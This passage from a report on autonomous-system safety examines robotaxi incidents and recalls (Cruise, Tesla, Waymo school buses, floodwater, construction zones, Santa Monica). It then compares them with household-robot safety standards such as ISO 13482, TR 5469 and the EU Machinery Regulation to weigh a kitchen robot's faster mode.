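Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The crash statistics discussed earlier rely on such reports. An analyst reading Cruise's first reports would have concluded that another driver had thrown the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path and that the robotaxi had stopped.

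### Glare, fog and dust

Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system must watch the road, be ready to take over at any moment and accept responsibility for the car. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in about 2.4 million Teslas. The agency had identified four crashes in which cars using the system entered areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

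NHTSA opened the evaluation to determine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. If the camera images held too little information for any software to find the pedestrian, the system's performance fell short. If the software detected the glare but had no instruction to slow down, the specification was inadequate. The driver's failure to intervene fits neither category. The evaluation was meant to find out which of these applied, so opening it is not in itself evidence of a defect.

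The four crashes are weak evidence of how often the software failed. A human was responsible for each car, and drivers may have corrected the software many times in similar glare without a crash or a report.

NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

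### The stopped school bus

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may cross in front of it where drivers can't see them. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to the extended stop arm, the arm that keeps children clear of the front bumper, and children getting off. NHTSA described this in *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

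Waymo gave its own explanation in December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA for 3,067 vehicles. Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

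The feature already existed, but it began to cause trouble only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, so that it sometimes treated the car as blocking a bus when the bus was waiting for children.

The fault therefore involved both kinds of ISO 21448 insufficiency. The prediction was wrong, which is a performance insufficiency, and the rule that acted on it was incomplete because it did not give stopping for a flashing school bus priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo's remedy corrected the priorities so that a wrong prediction alone would no longer set the car moving. Engineers would have had difficulty finding this fault by testing only the changed component, because it arose from how the new predictions affected an old rule.

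Waymo said that its sensors and collision avoidance worked fully while its cars passed the buses, and that no collisions occurred. Such a car is less dangerous than one that fails to detect children at all. But the law requires drivers to wait partly because a child in front of a bus is hidden from view. A working sensor can't detect that child until the child steps out, when there may be too little time to stop.

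Waymo found the cause through its own monitoring in October, when engineers studied why cars were passing extended stop arms more often. The first event it attributed to this fault also took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

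The count of times the cars passed a school bus's stop arm worked like one of UL 4600's safety performance indicators, because it exposed a fault before anyone was hurt. The cars still drove with the fault for eight weeks after the first known event.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, including one in which a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient,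 according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to KSAT that the updates had made the company's cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

### After the school-bus remedy

On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of an undivided road. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

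The correction to the software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the immediate error was the agent's. Waymo had added remote staff as a check on uncertain perception, but here the agent overruled a correct stop. A safer design would let a single answer from remote staff keep a car stopped, but would require more than one before the car could move while its cameras still showed a stop arm. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

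Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, which partly supports Peña's comparison. But human drivers are a low benchmark for this task, and the law requires every vehicle to stop.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a remedy worked, on 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

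The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix. Suppose 20 incidents happened in those two months and 25 in the next eight months of school. Most would have come after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. NHTSA marked both Waymo's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the actual rate before or after the remedy.

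Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is consistent with a later fix having worked, and Austin's evidence is better than most because at least some of the district's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. But a citation requires someone to record the event and pursue it, and schools were closed for part of the period. Counts of how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus and how often they passed it would be much stronger evidence, and Waymo should be able to supply both from its own monitoring.

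### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to flooding it could not safely cross. The software detected that the water might be too deep, but the car drove in at reduced speed. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

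The perception system had detected the hazard, so the fault was mainly in how the car was designed to respond. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain detection when the worst outcome is a jolt, but in deep water a car can lose control even at low speed. A kitchen robot that slows its hand when it detects a possible person has the same weakness if the hand is holding a pan of hot oil.

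As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow its cars' operational design domain, excluding more conditions in which they might meet floodwater on a fast road. Avoiding floodwater therefore depends more on forecasts and less on the car. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

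Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix without recognizing them. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

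Better recognition of cones and signs would help a car that didn't identify the construction zone, but not one that identified it and entered to get away from something else. Waymo made changes to address both problems, and also programmed its cars to slow when they detect that they might be in a construction zone. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

All 13 described events took place on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so one road closure that the software misinterprets can affect a whole group of them. This clustering undermines a Poisson calculation of test mileage.

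Despite the remedy, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame in November. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from driverless operation on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an imminent hazard and noted that the Burlingame incident had come "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, but continues to operate on surface streets. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

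Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had not finished developing a remedy when it announced the recall, and it reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November. As in the Tempe crash, the software needed to retain information about a person through an interruption, which was a change of class in Tempe and a blocked view here. A household robot has the same problem if it loses track of a child who walks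 behind a kitchen island.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

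Waymo said publicly that its software detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. By Waymo's account, the software neither missed the child nor reacted slowly.

According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution before the impact, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency also expects to examine how the car is meant to behave in school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

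If Waymo's figures are right, the stopping formula implies that the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car traveling at just under 16 mph, so driving a little more than 1 mph slower would have prevented the contact. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns reactions after the child appears. It does not address whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly past double-parked cars at a school.

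If NHTSA finds a shortfall, it is likely to be in the specification. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. A similar rule for driving near a school would require the car to assume that a child is behind each parked vehicle. The car would need scene understanding to recognize when that rule applies, because a double-parked SUV outside an office at midday calls for less caution.

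### Missed objects and misread situations

These cases are not a random sample of what goes wrong. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation because a television station had broadcast a video, and the Santa Monica one because Waymo had to report the collision. The NTSB got involved because Herzberg died. An error enters the public record if it causes harm, someone films it, or the company's own monitoring picks it up, so a missed detection that hurts nobody may never be recorded.

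In most of the cases below, the software detected the relevant objects but misinterpreted what they meant or what would happen next. This doesn't establish that misinterpretation is more common than failure to detect. Misinterpretations such as driving around a school bus are much easier to notice than missed pedestrians, because the bus driver and children see them and a camera sometimes records them. Companies also have some choice in how they describe a defect. Waymo's description of the May construction-zone events uses "and/or", which leaves unclear how often each kind of error occurred.

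Driverless cars also hit physical objects. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo recalled software on 1,212 cars because they could collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. A household robot with fewer and cheaper sensors than a Waymo car might miss objects more often, so the mix of errors in this table is not a reliable forecast for such a robot.

| Case | What the sensors registered | How the software interpreted it, and what the car did | Where the shortfall lay | Type of error |
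|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Herzberg, from 5.6 seconds before impact | Kept changing her class and lost her direction of travel; did not brake | Specification and performance; the distracted supervisor was outside both | Misread situation |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | An impact, and the woman's legs on a side camera | Treated it as a side collision and pulled over with her underneath | Performance and specification | Missed person and misread situation |
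| Tesla, supervised system, 2024 investigation | Camera images in glare, fog or dust | Under investigation; the cars crashed while drivers were responsible | Under investigation | Possibly missed objects |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | The bus, with working sensors | Calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle and drove on | Specification and performance | Misread situation |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | The bus; the car stopped | Sent a question to remote staff and drove on after a wrong answer | Mainly outside both: human error in remote assistance | Misread situation, by a person |
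| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed but did not stop | Mainly specification | Misread situation |
| Waymo, Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | Not public in detail | Did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them | Performance | Missed signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Not public in detail | Failed to recognize the zone, put another hazard first, or both; drove between the cones | Performance, specification or both | Missed object, misread situation or both |
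| Waymo, Interstate 280, November 2026 | Not public in detail | Tried to pass patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic | Not yet established | Probably misread situation |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, 2026 recall | The officer, until something blocked the view | Obeyed the officer's directions, then had a collision after losing sight of the officer | Not yet established | Person lost from view |
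| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | The child, on emerging from behind the SUV, by Waymo's account | Braked hard but hit the child at under 6 mph, by Waymo's account | Under investigation; possibly the specified speed near schools | No missed object established |

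## Rules and safety record of household robots

Regulators can require a robotaxi company to report its crashes and can bar its cars from a freeway. A household robot is a consumer product, so its maker answers mainly to product-safety law and to machine-safety standards, which are usually voluntary. The main international standard for robots that work close to people outside factories is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. A replacement was in the last stage of approval in June 2026.

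### The 2014 edition of ISO 13482

ISO (2014) excludes toys, medical devices and robots faster than 20 km/h. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, describes the three types of personal care robot the committee had in mind: person carriers, wearable robots such as exoskeletons, and mobile servant robots such as household assistants. The kitchen robot is a mobile servant robot.

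The committee foresaw that such a machine could misjudge its surroundings. The contents list published by SFS, the Finnish standards body, includes clauses on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", safety-related speed control, and environmental sensing.

Under ISO 13849-1, how reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. The kitchen robot, for example, checks for people before it speeds up. If its hand carries a pan of hot oil, the injury could be permanent. People are often in the kitchen, and a toddler can hardly dodge a hand moving at 1 meter per second. All three factors are at their worst, so the check must meet performance level e, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the robot carried only towels and could cause no more than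 a bruise, the check would need only level c, with the other two factors unchanged. The camera check in the earlier illustrative calculation went wrong once in 2,000 hours, 5,000 times as often as level e allows.

The first edition's drafters already doubted that sensors could meet the strictest level. The draft that Jacobs summarizes required level e for collision avoidance in the larger person carriers, but its drafters added in a footnote that sensing mechanisms might not achieve it. In that case, the maker had to reduce the sensors' systematic limits as far as reasonably practicable. The footnote applied to vehicles that carry people, but a household robot's maker has the same difficulty when a working sensor misses a person.

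Jacobs also describes the order in which a maker should reduce risks. The maker first removes as much danger as possible through design, for example by using weak motors. It may add safeguards that rely on control systems, but only where design is insufficient, and it may leave a risk to a warning in the manual only when neither will work. The faster mode fits this order badly, because a maker who already has a slow, fairly safe robot would be adding a danger and then relying on a safeguard to contain it.

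### The revision

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is the draft that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024. It extends the 2014 standard from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses, and drops the clauses on person carriers. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety", whereas the 2014 edition also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate. It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, so the most familiar household robots are mostly outside its scope.

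In the draft, ISO defines a hazardous speed as the speed of a point on the robot that creates an unacceptable risk. The definition contains no number, and engineers may measure the speed relative to something else, such as a person walking toward the robot's hand. The maker therefore has to work out whether 0.25 or 1.0 meters per second is hazardous for its own robot, with whatever the hand is holding.

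The draft lists speed control and object sensing among the safety-related control functions. A normative annex, which a maker must follow to claim compliance, sets the performance these functions need. To find the required level, the maker estimates the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety function as a chain that runs from the sensor through the processing logic to the machine's output. If the kitchen robot's cameras can raise its speed limit, the cameras and the neural network that processes their images belong to that chain. The maker then has to show that the whole chain reaches the required level, and a level d speed monitor at the end is not enough.

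For sensors, ISO refers in the draft to IEC 61496, which covers protective equipment such as laser scanners, and IEC/TS 62998-1, which covers safety-related sensors that protect people. ISO also cautions that makers have to consider whether the walking and reaching speeds from ISO 13855, used in the separation calculation above, suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

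The clause on autonomous decisions takes up less than two pages. It has the same headings as the clauses on most other hazards, such as static electricity or noise: safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. A maker can use it to organize its work on the risk of wrong decisions by the robot, but it is too short for much detail on how to test a neural network.

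ISO registered the final draft of the revised ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, on 24 July 2025, according to a catalog entry from the standards seller iTeh. In June 2026 ISO still listed the revision as "in the approval phase". By August the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The advertisement suggests that the revision was published during 2026, but Intertek may have used the expected date.

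### Objections to the revision

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) is an interview with Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In its introduction, the magazine criticizes the revised standard for setting no limits, proposing no test methods and including no means of enforcement. Lee argues more narrowly that the standard has no binding criteria or tests for hazards that arise from how a robot and a person affect each other.

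The broader criticism is only partly right. ISO published test methods for ISO 13482 in a separate 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, listed among the robot standards in *Trust and Safety* (2021). But a technical report gives guidance, and a maker can comply with the standard without using it. The 2024 draft limits how often safety functions may fail, but it leaves the figures for hazardous speed and force to a risk assessment. Work continues on data about how much force a body can tolerate, and ISO has a working group on biomechanical data and on methods for validating contact between people and robots.

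Governments are responsible for enforcement. Jacobs explains that in the European Union, a product is presumed to meet the law if its maker follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU recognizes for this purpose. The standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't follow it has to prove safety some other way.

Lee's narrower objection, that people change their behavior around a robot they trust, is harder to answer. Suppose a family notices that the kitchen robot always slows down when someone approaches, so they stop watching it and start reaching past it. If a person now moves into the path of the fast hand in 5 of 10 missed detections, up from 1 of 10, injuries rise fivefold even though the network detects people as well as before. A test of the robot alone would not reveal this. Lee also argues that older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots, are not systematically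 represented in the working groups that decide whose movements count as normal.

Current test objects support his concern about who counts as normal. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe tests of whether a safety sensor can detect a person. Under one part of IEC 61496, testers use cylinders and cones to represent a body, a leg or another body part. They cover these objects in a black material that reflects 1.8 percent of the light, like black corduroy trousers, then in white and in retroreflective material. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, uses two dark cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down.

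These objects are good tests for a laser scanner, which only has to receive enough reflected light. Including the retroreflective piece makes sense because two car models failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. But a network that recognizes people by their appearance might ignore a black cylinder and still detect every adult, or detect the cylinder and miss a crawling infant. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the industrial standards also assume healthy working adults who have been briefed on the risks. Children and frail people in public places may not know what a robot can do and may be unable to avoid it, and the same is true at home.

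Specialists in occupational safety and product certification tested three robots in public places between 2023 and 2025, using industrial test procedures they had adapted. Two of the robots clean, and the third, Pepper, assists visitors in a library. The specialists concluded that evaluators of such robots should share a procedure for choosing and documenting their measures, always including safety, instead of using one fixed set. Under that approach, the maker of a kitchen robot would still have to devise its own test for people the robot fails to detect.

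### AI inside a safety function, or guarded by one

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers any kind of machine. It distinguishes three ways developers can use AI: inside a safety function, so that safety depends on the AI's output; to run a machine while a conventional safety function guards it; or as a tool for designing safety functions.

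The table applies the distinction to the kitchen robot. The speeds are illustrative, as before.

| Arrangement | Is the network inside the safety function? | Hand speed if the network misses a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans movements, and a rated speed monitor always enforces 0.25 m/s | No | Up to 0.25 m/s |
| The network can lower the limit to 0.1 m/s near a child but never raise it above 0.25 | No, if 0.25 m/s is already safe enough | Up to 0.25 m/s |
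| The network raises the limit to 1.0 m/s when it detects nobody | Yes | Up to 1.0 m/s |
| A rated presence sensor raises the limit, and the network only plans movements | No | Up to 0.25 m/s if the presence sensor works |

In the third arrangement, the speed monitor, a conventional function, enforces the limit of 1.0 meters per second. A maker might therefore claim that a conventional function still guards the robot, but this holds only if that speed is acceptable next to a person.

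ISO/IEC explains why it is hard to justify using a neural network inside a safety function. Engineers can show that a model meets functional-safety requirements when it is transparent and sufficiently complete, as when a known physical law connects its inputs to its outputs. Developers usually turn to machine learning when no such law is available. A learned model is also limited by its training data. Further training on common cases can make it worse at handling rare but real ones, and continuous updates reduce the value of earlier tests.

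If a network always overlooks a child under a blanket, functional-safety engineers call this a systematic failure. ISO/IEC defines that as a failure that follows deterministically from a specific cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or a similar factor can eliminate. The countermeasures in TR 5469 include different kinds of redundant system, mechanisms that detect trouble and switch to a fallback, and a supervising function that keeps the machine within fixed constraints. The supervising function is the most useful for a household robot, because a robot restricted to slow movements can still do chores such as clearing a table.

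TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are writing a successor in several parts, the technical specification TS 22440. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. A maker who puts a neural network inside a safety function in 2026 therefore can't rely on finished examples.

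Certifiers have already accepted one kind of speed limit that depends on sensing people nearby. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, an industrial arm that can reach 10 meters per second, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 by a Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS. The arm operates without a fence, monitoring the space around it and adjusting its speed. Mantis says all the arm's safety features meet performance level d.

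This is a company's own announcement, but it shows that a perception-dependent limit can be certified. Mantis attributes the ability to "range-based object detection", which measures how far away things are. An arm can slow down for anything within a certain distance without checking whether it is a person. A kitchen robot that did this would slow down for every cup and plate it reached for. Melonie Wise, a robotics executive interviewed in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, made the same point about humanoids: "If your safety principle is never touch anything, it makes it very hard". To move fast near a plate and slowly near a hand, the robot has to tell them apart, which brings the learned network back into the safety function.

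### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. For a few kinds of product, it requires an independent body approved by a member state to take part in the compliance assessment, even if the maker has followed every harmonized standard. These products include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. They also include machines with such a system built in, but for those machines the requirement covers only that system.

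In default mode, the kitchen robot's rated speed monitor contains no machine learning, so this rule would not apply to it. The rule could apply to the network that selects the faster limit. Humanoid Intel, a trade site, says the regulation requires a new assessment for robots with AI-based safety functions, but the legal wording is narrower. A maker could argue that a network trained once and then frozen does not evolve by itself. An assessor could reply that the network's behavior came from machine learning and changes with every update.

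The regulation also requires the control systems of autonomous machines with self-evolving behavior to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data about its software's safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep those data for a year. An investigator could use the record to establish that the kitchen robot raised its speed limit at 18:42 because it detected nobody, but the record, like the robot's other logs, would not show a child the cameras had missed.

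The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, and a maker might try to classify a kitchen robot as such an appliance. ISO's drafters evidently expect the regulation to cover service robots, because an annex of the 2024 draft relates the standard to the regulation's requirements.

### Home robots on the market

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average humanoid is 163 centimeters tall and weighs 66 kilograms. All the robots except those made by 1X and Clone have outer coverings of metal alloy, carbon fiber or hard plastic.

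In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO. The price was $20,000, and the first American deliveries were planned for 2026. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, and its low weight reduces the harm if it falls on someone. If NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Also in October 2025, another American company, Figure, presented Figure 03, a humanoid designed for homes.

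There are no reliable public figures for how many general-purpose robots work in homes in late 2026, or for the share of their working time spent under remote human control. That share matters because an employee who steers the arm also watches for people in the camera image. An hour without an accident is then evidence about the hardware and the operator, but little evidence about whether the network would have detected the same people. Remote control also adds a danger, because with a signal delay of 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at 1 meter per second travels 30 centimeters before the operator's reaction begins to take effect.

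Makers advertise how much their robots can lift and how fast they can walk, but a buyer can't infer from these figures how fast a robot's hand is allowed to move beside a person. No public test results show how often perception errors cause any home robot to wrongly relax a speed or force limit.

A conventional robot arm becomes safe when the controller cuts power and applies the brakes, but a humanoid that loses power can topple. Prather and Keller warn that a machine weighing more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. A standard for robots that need power to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, is due in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, but it covers industrial robots. ISO is also developing requirements common to industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft in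 April 2026. According to its scope, people "with any age or ability" may use service robots.

### Injuries, complaints and recalls

No public database counts injuries from general-purpose home robots, and nobody has published the hours of use needed to calculate an injury rate. American manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. They don't have to report every contact between a robot and a person, whereas robotaxi companies once had to report every contact on the road. The lack of a known pattern of injuries could therefore mean that the robots are safe, that there are very few of them, or that nobody outside the manufacturers hears about the incidents.

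In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The claims are unproven, and none involves an injury in a customer's home. A laboratory can measure a robot's force, so a maker could answer such claims by publishing the force of its robot's hand at each speed limit.

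Even a record with no serious injuries would be weak evidence of safety at the current scale. If 1,000 robots worked two hours a day for six months without seriously injuring anyone, they would run for about 365,000 hours. At 95 percent confidence, that would rule out only rates above one serious injury in about 122,000 hours, or roughly one a year for every 170 robots. If remote operators were in control for half of that time, the upper limit on the injury rate for autonomous operation would be twice as high. If the robots never used a faster mode, the record would not support any claim about that mode.

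## Whether the evidence from cars carries over to the home

Humanoid robots are beginning to reach homes. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Figure placed its third-generation robot in real homes for early testing in late 2025, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a home-capable robot for $4,900. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* is more cautious and names capability, cost and safety as remaining barriers. Makers have little injury data of their own, so anyone defending a faster mode will probably point to driverless cars.

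### The argument that it carries over

The public already lives with machines whose safe movement depends on learned perception. Waymo's cars give about 500,000 rides a week, according to leeander's blog post *The Cost of Watching Humans*. Regulators allow these cars on the road even though no rated limit makes them harmless to a pedestrian they fail to detect. When the cars kept misreading closed lanes, California barred them from its freeways but still allowed them on other streets. A kitchen robot can do much less damage than a two-ton car, so the case for allowing it on similar terms seems stronger.

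Many of the methods engineers use to judge such machines also apply outside traffic. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends hazard analysis, safety cases and scenario-based testing to robot makers. It also describes Halos, a framework that the chipmaker Nvidia built on safety architectures for automated vehicles and now applies to humanoids and industrial robots. UL Solutions sells assessments of this kind, so its recommendation is weak evidence. But the York researchers who organized tests of autonomous navigation around the clauses of ISO 21448 are outside that business and reached a similar view.

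A 2,000-kilogram car at 48 km/h carries about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy. If the moving part of the kitchen robot's arm and its load act like a mass of 5 kilograms, the hand carries 2.5 joules when it moves at 1 meter per second, about 1/72,000 as much.

That comparison holds only for the arm's own motion. *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots* reports Rodney Brooks's warning that doubling a humanoid's size multiplies its mass, and with it the kinetic energy of a fall, by eight. The energy actually grows by a factor closer to sixteen, because the body also falls twice as far. An average humanoid, at 66 kilograms and 163 centimeters, releases roughly 500 joules when it falls over. What the robot is carrying can matter even more. A liter of frying oil at 180°C holds around 300,000 joules of heat above room temperature, more than the moving car's kinetic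 energy. The pan is far less deadly than the car because only the oil that reaches someone's skin does harm, but a calculation based on the speed of the hand leaves out the burn hazard.

### The argument that it does not

A car cannot do its job at a harmless speed. When a regulator approves a robotaxi, the realistic alternative is a human driver, who also has to see people to avoid them.

The alternative to the kitchen robot's faster mode is its slower mode, whose limit holds whether or not the cameras detect anyone. By using the faster mode, the maker would give up some of that protection. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is relative to human drivers. It is not evidence of what happens when a machine replaces a rated limit with one that depends on perception, because no car fleet ever had such a rated limit.

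The extra speed is also less useful in a kitchen. Suppose the robot clears 40 items from a table, its hand travels 2 meters for each, and looking and gripping take 10 seconds per item regardless of how fast the hand moves. The job takes 12 minutes at 0.25 meters per second and 8 minutes at 1.0. The robot has no passenger waiting to arrive, and it could do the work after the family has gone to bed.

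A maker could reply that if people find slow robots useless, they will keep carrying hot pans past their toddlers themselves, and some toddlers will get burned. That could be true, but the maker would have to show that a four-minute delay determines whether a family uses the robot, and that using it prevents injuries.

The better reply is that a robot with a fixed limit still has to understand the scene. In a forum post, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which it can do at any speed. They claim that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. This overstates the gap, since ISO 13482 has a clause on wrong autonomous decisions, though a thin one. Another post, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, calls the prevention of bumps a solved problem and argues that the foundation model's decisions go unguarded. "Solved" is fair for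 a slow, empty hand, but a faster mode would reopen the problem. Both posts give a maker good reasons to add restrictions based on perception, but no reason to remove a safety-rated one.

### Road and home compared

| | On the road | In the home |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Traffic law settles who yields, and most people roughly follow it | Nobody has right of way over a robot arm |
| Maps | Companies map streets before they start a service | A robot can learn one kitchen well, but chairs move and every home differs |
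| Contact with people | Any contact is a failure | Handing over a cup or helping someone stand requires it |
| Objects | Mostly road users, signs, barriers and debris | Thousands of objects, whose danger depends on contents and arrangement |
| Crash reporting | Operators must report crashes to NHTSA | No equivalent duty to report contacts |
| Human baseline | Police records and traffic counts | No injury rate for people reaching past each other |
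| Remote staff | Trained staff answer questions and suggest routes | A maker's employee may steer the arm directly |
| Value of extra speed | Without it there is no usable service | Some minutes saved on each chore |

Maps are the only point of comparison on which the home may be easier than the road. A car sees a given street corner for a few seconds, while a kitchen robot works in the same dozen square meters every day and can learn where its blind spots are. But this advantage applies only to that kitchen. The maker needs evidence that holds across all the homes it sells to, so it has to gather that evidence in many of them.

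Rules help less on the road than the table suggests. In the Embedded interview *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman points out that a sensible driver crosses a double yellow line to get around a fallen tree. But a car at least has a rule to start from, whereas the people in a home may give a robot conflicting orders. Tsai and colleagues imagine a homeowner who bars the robot from a room and a guest who then asks it to go in. Current robot models generally take an image and an instruction as input, with nothing to indicate whose instruction takes priority.

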